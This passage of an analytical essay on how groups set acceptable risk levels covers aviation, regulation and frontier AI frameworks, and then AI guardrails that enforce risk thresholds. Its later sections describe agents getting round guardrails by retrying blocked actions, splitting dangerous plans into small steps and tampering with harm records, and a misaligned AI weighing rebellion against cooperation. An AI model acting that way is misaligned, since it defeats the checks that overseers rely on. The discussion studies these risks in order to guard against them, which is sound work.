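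Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), rather than individual companies, sets this limit. The FAA gives the number in its guidance. The regulation itself, at least in the older wording that CustomsMobile reproduces, requires such failures to be "extremely improbable" without giving a number. A draft of the guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2022), describes acceptable ways of showing compliance but allows others. A manufacturer can therefore choose its design and its method of analysis, but it can't pick a looser limit because its customers would accept more risk. The FAA's 2024 final rule, *System Safety Assessments*, made the criteria more uniform across an aircraft's systems.

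Every airline's aircraft must meet the same limit, so cautious passengers get some of the protection that a minimum rule would give them, even though the most cautious people don't set the limit.

### What an average life-saving is worth

American agencies often set safety rules by comparing costs with the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental guidance* (2021) bases this value on what people are willing to pay to avoid fatal risks. The department updates the figure for prices and real incomes, and it has risen from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay an average of $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $14.2 million and could expect one fewer death among them.

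This works like averaging, but it averages willingness to pay rather than acceptable risk levels. Suppose the dam is worth $60 a year to each of the five residents. A resident who accepts a risk of at most 1 per million for that $60 implicitly values a statistical life at $60 million, while one who accepts 1,000 per million values it at $60,000.

| Highest risk accepted for $60 (per million) | Implied value of a statistical life |
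|---|---|
| 1 | $60 million |
| 10 | $6 million |
| 20 | $3 million |
| 50 | $1.2 million |
| 1,000 | $0.06 million |

The average is about $14.1 million, by coincidence close to the official figure. Write b for the benefit to each person and V for the average value. The dam passes the test if

p ≤ b / V = n / (1/t₁ + 1/t₂ + … + 1/tₙ)

The right-hand side is the harmonic mean of the tolerances, 4.3 per million, which is also the limit we get by averaging the years per death. This mean depends mostly on the most cautious resident, who accounts for $12 million of the $14.1 million, whereas the arithmetic mean depended mostly on the boldest.

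Her influence also depends on her income. If she were just as afraid but could afford only $10 to avoid a risk of 1 per million, the average would fall to about $4.1 million and the limit would rise to about 15 per million, weakening protection for every resident.

Official practice also differs from averaging the residents' wishes because officials don't survey the valley. They use one national figure, which economists derive largely from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) instructs analysts to test their results with $5.2 million and $12.9 million, alongside the main figure of $9.1 million. These tests show how much a conclusion depends on the chosen value, but they don't give residents with unusual tolerances any say.

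The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Valuing Life: A Plea for Disaggregation* (2004) that if the purpose is to respect what people would pay, the value placed on preventing a death should vary with the person and the type of risk. Suppose a poor buyer would pay $30 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, and a safety rule that removes it adds $100 to the price of her car. The rule passes a cost-benefit test that values preventing a death at $14.2 million, but she pays $70 more than the extra safety is worth to her. Sunstein accepts that the case changes when somebody else pays, because she then gets the extra safety for free.

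Lower values for poor people would, however, give companies a reason to put dangerous plants where poor people live. The five residents also share one dam, so separate values could change how much weight each resident gets but couldn't give each a different level of safety. Varying the value by type of risk is easier. HSE, for instance, considers higher values appropriate for risks that people seem strongly averse to.

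In 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that counted the life of a person under 18 at twice the adult value. It withdrew the guidance in a notice in the Federal Register (2026) on 24 February 2026 and returned to one value for all ages. The notice cites a 2023 comment by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who saw "no sound rationale" for the proposal. Small children can't say how much risk they accept or what they would pay to avoid it, so any value for them has to come from adults.

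### Sensitive lungs and cautious minds

The US Clean Air Act seems at first to follow the minimum rule, because it requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set national air standards that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. Congress passed this part of the law in 1970 and intended the standards to protect sensitive groups, such as people with asthma, though not necessarily the most sensitive individual. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the agency may not consider costs when setting these standards.

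But the law protects people whose bodies are more easily harmed, who aren't necessarily the people who accept the least risk. Write kᵢ for the yearly risk that one unit of pollution causes for person i. Someone who tolerates a risk of tᵢ accepts pollution up to

tᵢ / kᵢ

Suppose everyone accepts a yearly risk of 20 per million, and one unit of pollution causes a risk of 1 per million for a healthy person and 10 per million for a person with asthma. The healthy person then accepts 20 units and the person with asthma accepts 2, although both tolerate the same risk. A standard of 2 units keeps everyone's risk at or below 20 per million. A healthy but anxious person who tolerates only 1 per million would want a standard of 1 unit, but a law that protects sensitive groups doesn't entitle him to it.

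The case for the asthma patient is therefore much easier to make, because she needs cleaner air to be as safe as her neighbours, while the anxious man wants more safety than his neighbours do. Other regulators make similar allowances. HSE uses different criteria when it advises on building schools, hospitals and old people's homes near chemical plants, and Koessler and colleagues report stricter thresholds for American oil and gas facilities near schools, hospitals and prisons. Prisoners may be healthy, but they are still vulnerable because they can't leave when something goes wrong.

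### AI developers choose for everyone

Companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems have more freedom than aircraft manufacturers to decide what risk is acceptable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. The same year, Koessler and colleagues found that companies didn't appear to have clear limits on how likely and how severe a harm they would accept.

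Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They thought estimates of AI risk were still too unreliable for companies to base every decision on risk thresholds, and that a firm limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. Ultimately, they thought regulators were the most legitimate actors to define acceptable risk.

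Campos and colleagues likewise argue that regulators should set the level through democratically legitimate processes. They use "risk tolerance" to mean the total risk a society will accept from AI, not one person's limit. A developer that decides which safeguards are good enough has implicitly chosen a level for society. Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues want developers to state the level openly, consult the public and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

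Published policies fall well short of this. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria in December 2025. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. No developer described a process for setting its risk tolerance, and almost all scored zero on seeking outside guidance or public input. Google DeepMind scored 10% on that criterion for referring to research and industry forums.

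Some companies specified which harms they meant. xAI named more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, and OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither gave a threshold, the highest probability of such harm that it would accept.

The low scores call for some caution. Stelling and colleagues assessed only the published frameworks, and a company may do more in private or less than it promises. They work at SaferAI, which also produced most of the benchmark, and they describe it as aspirational. Anthropic, which had the highest score, released a new framework in February 2026 that the assessment doesn't cover. These doubts apply less to the finding on public input, because it would be hard for a company to consult the public in secret.

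Some frameworks also let a developer judge its risk by what competitors do. In the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another company developed equally dangerous capabilities without them, since it would then add little to the risk. OpenAI's framework had a similar clause. These clauses move an industry towards the maximum rule, because the company that accepts the most risk lets the others loosen their limits.

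*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that total risk can grow unnoticed when developers measure only the increase over a shifting baseline. Suppose two companies take turns releasing systems, and each accepts up to one percentage point more risk than the other's latest system carries. After ten releases the risk could reach 10%, although neither company approved an increase of more than one point.

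### What the law leaves to developers

European law gives regulators a way to examine these choices. A developer of a general-purpose system that poses systemic risks can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice and submitting its framework to the EU AI Office. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that the code requires developers to apply criteria for acceptable risk and include a safety margin. The margin should allow for mistakes in testing, later gains in capability and safeguards that people get around. Developers must also give their reasons for releasing a system.

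The code doesn't set an acceptable probability, so each developer writes its own criteria and the AI Office reviews them. In aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable probability and the manufacturer shows that its aircraft meets it. The European system could move toward this if officials rejected criteria they found too loose and published their reasons.

California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating them. The law defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident, but sets no maximum acceptable probability. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law also doesn't require a developer's commitments to be strict, so a developer can make violations less likely by committing to less.

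Neither law requires anyone to ask the people who bear the risk what they would accept. The result resembles the maximum rule whenever one company can expose everybody to the risk by acting alone. The match isn't exact, because a company's decision depends on its investors and competitors as well as its leaders' attitudes, and officials can still intervene.

### How much extinction risk would people accept?

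Even if a regulator wanted to set the number, it would depend heavily on one assumption. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers a society that can use AI for as long as it likes. In his simplest example, each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Both the growth and the danger end when the society stops using AI.

Jones assumes that a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption, a ratio based on the value of a statistical life. Write c for consumption as a multiple of its starting level, and γ for relative risk aversion. The higher γ is, the faster the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. The value of a year of life, in years of consumption, is then 6 + ln c if γ = 1, and otherwise

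v(c) = (6 + 1/(γ − 1)) · c^(γ − 1) − 1/(γ − 1)

Another year of AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of losing everything. It is worth the risk as long as v(c) is below 10%/1% = 10. With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, so the society should stop when c reaches 11/7, or about 1.57.

| Risk aversion γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times the start | 33% |
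| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times the start | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times the start | 2% |

Every row uses the same growth, yearly danger and initial value of life. Raising γ from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable chance of extinction from one in three to about one in 23, and economists regard both values of γ as plausible.

The tolerance formula for a single project shows why. Suppose AI either made everyone infinitely rich at once or killed them all. With γ = 1, utility has no upper limit, so a person would accept almost any chance of death. With γ = 2, even infinite wealth raises utility only from 6 to 7, so the highest acceptable risk is 1/7, or about 14%. With γ = 3, it is about 8%.

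Jones's rates of growth and danger are illustrative, and his model treats society as one person, so it doesn't cover how to decide when people disagree. If three people had the three values of γ in the table, the minimum rule would allow a 2% chance of extinction and the maximum rule 33%. The equal-weight average of their tolerances would be 13%, while the tolerance calculated from their average γ would be only 4%.

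Jones finds that even quite risk-averse people would accept much more danger from AI if it also lengthened their lives through better medicine, because they would then be trading one risk of death against another. Old and ill people might gain most from this trade, while young people would have more years to lose.

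## What changes when an AI enforces the chosen level?

Regulators enforce risk limits through permits, inspections and fines, and an inspector who finds a dam slightly over its limit can give the owner time to repair it. An AI enforcing the limit estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds the group's threshold. A person may propose the action, but most research on the idea concerns proposals from other AI systems.

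*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a guardrail mathematically. The guardrail considers many theories of how the world works. Each theory has a probability of being true given the data so far, and each predicts its own probability of harm. The paper compares the theories to members of a committee, one of whom is right, although nobody knows which. Averaging the members' predictions could miss a danger that only a minority sees. Following the most worried member is safe, but it lets a far-fetched theory block almost anything.

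Their compromise is to consult only plausible theories and use the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts. A theory is plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total probability of that theory and all more probable ones. Suppose there are three theories about a repair to the dam.

| Theory | Probability that it is true | Harm it predicts (per million) |
|---|---|---|
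| A | 90% | 5 |
| B | 9% | 50 |
| C | 1% | 5,000 |

The average prediction, weighted by probability, is 59 per million. If α is 5%, theory C doesn't count and the estimate is 50. If α is 0.5%, theory C counts and the estimate is 5,000. If the group had adopted the arithmetic mean of its five answers, 216 per million, the repair would go ahead in the first two cases but not in the third, where even the maximum rule's limit of 1,000 would block it. So α can matter more than the rule for combining tolerances, and an engineer may choose α without consulting the group.

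The reason to choose a low α is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail will then never underestimate the true probability of harm. This holds if the true theory is among those the system considers and α is smaller than δ times the probability that theory had before any data came in. If the true theory's initial probability was 10% and engineers want 95% confidence (δ = 5%), α must be below 0.5%.

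Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a payout exceeds a set amount. With a very low α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and the machine often exploded.

### Who gives the AI its number?

The mathematics works with any threshold, and the slot-machine experiment uses several. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that could serve as a guardrail. The paper recommends a more conservative threshold when the estimate is uncertain, but this only adjusts a threshold that somebody has already chosen.

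Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, separate the technical choices from the moral ones more clearly. They write that deciding what counts as harm is a normative decision and "should be human-made". They also distinguish a limit on each answer the system gives, which should allow for estimation error, from a limit on the risk of the whole deployment, which they call normative. But residents who disagree still need a rule for combining their preferred risk levels before they can give the system either limit.

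They would also have to answer a slightly different question from the one about the dam. The 2026 guardrail measures how much an answer raises the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)) where p is the probability of harm, compared with giving no answer. A limit of 0.69 on this increase lets the odds double, so it would permit a rise from 1 to 2 per million or from 10% to 18%. A resident who says that she accepts a yearly risk of 10 per million hasn't said whether she would accept either increase.

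### Each rule with an imperfect estimate

Suppose the AI's estimates can be wrong by up to 10 per million. To be safe, it allows an action only if the estimate plus 10 is within the threshold.

| Rule | Threshold (per million) | Highest estimate the AI allows |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1 | None |
| Four of the five must accept | 10 | 0 |
| Median | 20 | 10 |
| Arithmetic mean | 216 | 206 |
| Maximum | 1,000 | 990 |

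Under the minimum rule, the AI blocks everything, including actions whose estimated risk is zero, so the most cautious resident, who asked for a very safe dam, gets no dam. More accurate estimates would help, but checking them by experiment takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that a kind of action causes harm less than once in a million times, testers need about three million independent trials without any harm. For a limit of 1,000 per million, they need about 3,000.

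Rare large errors can also make a strict threshold ineffective. Suppose one time in 10,000, the AI mistakenly allows an action with a 10% chance of disaster. These mistakes alone add an average of 10 per million to the risk of each action, ten times what the minimum rule permits.

An AI agent that proposes actions may find such errors by trying repeatedly. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail for agents that operate computers, which labels each proposed action as allowed, unrelated to the user's instruction or unsafe. If it blocks an action, it returns a short explanation and the agent proposes another. This helps an agent that has made an honest mistake. But if a guardrail wrongly allows 1% of dangerous actions, and its errors are independent, an agent that tries 100 versions of a dangerous action has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The 2024 paper lists as an open problem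 how to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. An agent might also tamper with the records of harm from which the guardrail learns, so Bengio and colleagues suggest treating tampering as a harm in itself.

The maximum rule leaves plenty of room for estimation error, but it lets the most risk-tolerant person set the limit for everyone. In a group of millions, somebody will probably write 100% as their acceptable risk, and then the guardrail will never block anything. Without an enforcing AI, the bold resident still needs engineers and builders, and any of them can refuse to work on a dam they think is dangerous. If officials treat the AI's approval as sufficient, those refusals may no longer stop him.

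A weighted average already gives people a reason to exaggerate, and enforcement strengthens that reason because the result takes effect immediately. Enforcement may also give them new ways to cheat. Suppose that 10,000 townspeople each accept 10 per million and the ballot allows answers up to 1,000. Someone who creates 100 fake accounts and enters 1,000 for each raises the average to 19.8, while the median stays at 10. Someone who can edit the weights can raise the average without fake accounts. If the boldest of the five residents has a weight of 40% instead of 20%, and the others share the rest equally, the threshold rises from 216 to 412.

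### A limit on each action is not a limit on the total

The five residents stated the yearly risk they would accept from the dam. An AI that runs the dam might take 10,000 actions a year, such as opening gates and scheduling repairs. If an official enters the yearly figures as limits on each action, the total risk over the year can be very large. If the actions are independent, the chance that at least one causes harm follows the same formula as the chance of at least one misjudgement under the unilateralist's curse.

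| Rule | Limit on each action (per million) | Chance of at least one harm in 10,000 actions at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1 | 1% |
| Median | 20 | 18% |
| Arithmetic mean | 216 | 88% |
| Maximum | 1,000 | 99.995% |

The same thing happened in the slot-machine experiment, where even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per action. Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 actions, each with a 10% risk, carry a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

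To keep the total risk at 20 per million, the AI could allow only about 0.002 per million for each of the 10,000 actions. Even the maximum rule's total of 1,000 per million would allow only 0.1 per million for each. If estimates can be wrong by 10 per million, the AI would block every action under all the rules, so estimation error is a problem for bold groups too.

These figures assume that the actions fail independently and that each carries its full allowance of risk. If each of the 10,000 actions has a risk of 20 per million, but a single hidden crack would make them all fail together, the total risk is still 20 per million. An AI that treated the actions as independent would be far too strict.

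The AI could instead add up the estimated risks and stop when the year's total reaches the limit. Most actions carry almost no risk, so this would leave more of the limit for the few risky ones. But routine work might use up the limit by November and leave none for an urgent repair in December. Somebody would have to decide which actions have priority, and none of the rules for combining tolerances determines that.

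Limiting the total risk also prevents an agent from getting a dangerous plan approved by dividing it into small steps. A plan with a risk of 100 per million would exceed a limit of 20 per million, but ten steps that each add 10 would pass if the AI judged them separately.

### Discretion and exceptions

Suppose a storm fills the reservoir. Opening the gates would put people downstream at a 30 in a million risk of death, while keeping the gates closed would put them at a 400 in a million risk of death from a dam failure. An AI that limits the risk from each gate opening to 20 in a million would keep the gates closed, but a human operator could open them and explain the decision afterwards.

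Defining harm to include every flood death would avoid this mistake, because the 2026 guardrail compares the risk with and without its answer and could then approve advice to open the gates. But Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and say that cases where it isn't need separate analysis. An operator can recognise such a case during the storm, whereas the people who write the rules would have to recognise it in advance.

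Discretion in enforcement also affects what a limit means. If drivers know that the police ignore small violations, a limit of 100 km/h may in practice allow 110. Residents who expect the same leniency may ask for a stricter dam standard than they want enforced to the letter. The group should therefore ask its members again what level of risk they accept before it hands enforcement to an AI.

Human inspectors can be tired, biased or corrupt. An AI could apply the same limit to the mayor's dam as to everyone else's, although its estimates might still be biased. This consistency is valuable when the limit is good and even small violations can kill, but it does harm when the limit is bad, because people can no longer ignore it or show by breaking it that their neighbours' fears were exaggerated. An AI that controlled access to government files might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking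 the Pentagon Papers, but it might also have stopped someone from publishing the design of a bomb.

### A majority that meets no resistance

In the forum post *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg examines what would happen if a very powerful AI did what a group wanted. One version of this AI follows the Condorcet criterion from voting theory, so it must choose any option that would beat every other in a one-to-one vote. If 51% of people agreed about everything and wanted, even mildly, to see the other 49% suffer, the AI would have to hurt the minority as much as possible.

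Ordinary politics also uses majority votes, but the majority has to carry out what it decides. Persecuting 49% of the population could start a civil war, and people who barely care about the persecution won't vote to risk one. If an AI can impose the result without burden or danger to the majority, the majority loses its reason to compromise.

The same can happen without malice. Suppose 51% of a town lives on a hill and the rest live below a dam, and a weaker dam would save each household on the hill €5 a year. In ordinary politics, the people below could strike, block the building site or refuse to pay their taxes, and the people on the hill would probably give up the €5. If an AI controls the building work and enforces the majority's risk level, such protests may achieve much less.

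Cederborg considers several repairs and finds fault with each. In one, delegates would negotiate as if a randomly chosen person's vote would decide. This would give minorities some bargaining power, but it would give the most to people who threaten the most harm. A random draw among the five residents below the dam would give each an overall yearly death risk of 216 per million, the same as the arithmetic mean. Four of them would do better under any fixed level below 216, so the boldest resident could bargain for a level far above the median even if he wished nobody harm.

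Another repair would allow only actions that make nobody worse off. In a large population, every action, including doing nothing, makes somebody worse off, so the AI would have no permissible choice. If the AI instead rescales everyone's utilities to have the same variance and averages them, a person who wants exactly one outcome and considers all others equally bad can outvote billions of people with ordinary preferences.

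The argument has less force against an AI that only enforces a risk threshold, since a majority can't order it to attack anyone. The majority could still set a loose threshold for risks that fall on the minority, or a strict one for activities that only the minority enjoys. A constitution could limit this by capping everyone's risk, as HSE's ceiling does, and letting the majority choose only below the cap. Cederborg's case also assumes an AI that nobody can effectively resist. People can switch off a guardrail in a dam's control room, so the minority keeps some bargaining power as long as it can reach a working switch.

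Cederborg argues that each person needs meaningful influence over the preferences an AI adopts about that person, and that this is incompatible with an AI that simply does what a group wants. A personal ceiling on risk would give each person a little of this influence, but somebody would still have to choose the ceiling.

### One rescue or a hundred

An AI may make the same kind of decision thousands of times, and this can change which attitude to risk seems reasonable. It may also be unclear whether an artificial agent acts on behalf of its individual user or of the designers and regulators who control many such agents at once. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem.

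In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The second choice saves 1.5 people on average, but many human coordinators would choose the first, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that.

Suppose a designer has to settle 100 independent cases of this kind in the same way. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always taking the chance saves 150 on average, and the probability that it saves fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. Thoma thinks insisting on the certain rescue would then be unreasonably cautious.

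The two choices can come from the same attitude to risk. A coordinator with the risk function r(p) = p² values a single risky rescue at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 lives, so she prefers the certain rescue. If she considers all 100 cases together, she values the risky policy at about 141.5 lives, because the good and bad results mostly cancel out. Even if the designer measured her attitude more precisely, he couldn't work out which choice to build in without deciding whether to apply it to each case separately or to all 100 together.

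Thoma sees serious problems whether the agent follows individual users or its designer. If it follows the users, their caution will almost certainly lead to more deaths overall. If it follows the designer, it will sometimes save nobody when it could have saved someone for certain, and users may have to live with a choice they would never have made. She thinks that respect for reasonable disagreement is a reason to follow the users. The advantage of following the designer is that this takes into account the real consequences of a decision that covers every case.

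The argument for the designer depends on the cases being independent. If a fault in the software makes all 100 rescues fail together, repetition doesn't reduce the risk, and a cautious person would still have reason to prefer the certain rescues. The argument supports a weak dam even less, because when a dam fails, everyone below it is in danger at once.

A threshold also leaves out part of what Thoma's cautious agents care about. In her second example, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. Over 100,000 independent cases, staying in lane would kill 300 people on average and changing lanes 200. Thoma still expects many people to stay in lane, to rule out killing two. A limit of 0.2% on the chance of any death would make the car change lanes, while a limit of 0.05% on the chance of two deaths would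 make it stay. The car's choice here depends on how the harm is defined, even if everybody agrees on the probabilities.

### Assistants that follow their own users

In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a report funded by an OpenAI grant, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) ask a similar question about AI agents that act with little supervision. They distinguish proxies, which should copy their users' attitudes to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, whose attitudes developers should set or tightly constrain.

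*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* gives the example of Nate and Kate, who each want dinner at a new restaurant that takes no reservations. They have a 50% chance of getting in, and both value it more than twice as much as a mediocre restaurant where they are sure of a table. Nate takes the chance and Kate doesn't. Two assistants with the same information about restaurants would therefore have to act differently to serve them well. The paper compares these assistants to human representatives, such as the executor of an estate.

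An assistant has to measure Kate's caution before it can copy it. If her answers change as much between tasks as people's did in the experiments with balloons and card games, the assistant may copy the questionnaire's quirks instead of her attitude. The stakes at dinner are low, so she can correct a mistake the next day.

Her dinner also puts nobody else at risk. Suppose instead that the five residents below the dam each have an assistant that operates drones over the valley, and each assistant may expose everyone there to a yearly death risk equal to its user's tolerance. If every assistant uses its full allowance, each resident faces a yearly risk of about 1,081 per million. This is more than even the maximum rule would allow, although every assistant has followed its user's wishes. The most cautious resident gains little protection from her low tolerance, because her own assistant accounts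 for only 1 of the 1,081.

Assistants could follow their users' attitudes to risk when the users bear the risk, and stay within a common limit on the total risk the assistants impose on others. Even users who want control over their own machines may have reason to accept such a limit. Thoma cites work by Gogoll and Müller on self-driving cars, where everyone might choose a selfish setting even though all would prefer that everyone chose a more altruistic one. A mandatory setting would solve that problem, but people who want different levels of protection would still disagree about which setting to require.

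Developers have their own stake in this choice. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that reckless agents can expose them to legal, reputational and moral liability. A developer may therefore favour more caution than a user wants when an accident would lead to lawsuits, and pay less attention to harms nobody could trace to its product.

### Caution about an AI's own resources

Following a group's risk threshold is different from being risk-averse. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value extra money and other resources less the more they have. Such a system would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing.

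The aim is to make rebellion unattractive to an AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Suppose an AI's utility from w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w). It can rebel, with a 50% chance of seizing vast wealth, or cooperate, with a 51% chance of receiving a promised payment. If failure in either case leaves it with nothing, a payment of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. A risk-neutral AI would cooperate only for an enormous sum.

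This caution concerns what the AI might gain or lose, so it doesn't protect the people below a dam. An AI could be very careful with its own money and still approve a dangerous dam because it would lose nothing if the dam failed. Too much caution can also encourage misconduct. Forethought notes that an overly risk-averse AI might choose a 99% chance of stealing $10 over a 51% chance of earning $394 honestly. An AI that enforces a risk threshold doesn't need preferences about money to compare an estimate with that threshold.

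### Revising the level and appealing against it

When an AI enforces the risk level, the people affected depend on whoever controls the AI's threshold, definition of harm and allowance for error. *Ethical risk for AI* (2025) says people are at ethical risk when someone they depend on decides how an AI system will work and may wrong or harm them by failing in his or her responsibilities. On this account, the residents could be at risk from the official who sets the level even if their dam never fails.

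The group can reduce its dependence by controlling the important settings itself. In the example with three theories, lowering α from 5% to 0.5% raised the estimated harm from 50 to 5,000 per million. An engineer who can make that change alone can stop nearly any project without changing the threshold. The group should therefore require its own approval for any change to α, the definition of harm or the threshold, and keep a public record of these changes.

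If members can change their answers at any time, somebody who dislikes a project can block it under the minimum rule by changing their answer to 0 the day before the AI reviews it. If they can change their answers only once in ten years, they may have to live with a mistake for a decade. Having members review their answers once a year, before anyone knows which projects will come up, would make it harder to target a project and still let people learn from experience.

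Urgent changes need a separate procedure. Under Weitzman's voting rule, two of the five residents could tighten the limit, but four would have to agree to loosen it. This works when too much risk is worse than too little, but not in a valley where a strict limit on dams exposes everyone to deadlier floods.

Someone may appeal because she thinks the AI's risk estimate is wrong, or because she accepts the estimate but thinks the limit is wrong. Engineers should settle the first kind of appeal using evidence, and the group should settle the second. If one official handles both, he can loosen a limit he dislikes by accepting weak evidence that the estimates are too high.

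To challenge an estimate, people need to know how the AI reached it. The system in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* could return each probability with the statements behind it, so an expert could look for a false one. But the number of appeals may be a problem. If an AI reviews 10,000 actions a day and blocks 1% of them, a panel could face up to 100 appeals a day.

The owner of a blocked project knows there is a decision to appeal, but the people exposed to an allowed project may never hear of it. Unless the operator publishes allowed actions and their estimated risks, nearly all appeals will come from people who want the AI to allow more risk, and the resulting corrections will tend to make it more permissive.

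If any one of several people can override the AI, the unilateralist's curse returns. Requiring majority approval would make mistaken overrides much rarer, but during a storm there may be no time to gather a majority. The group could let the operator on duty open the gates alone, but require a majority for anything that can wait until morning.
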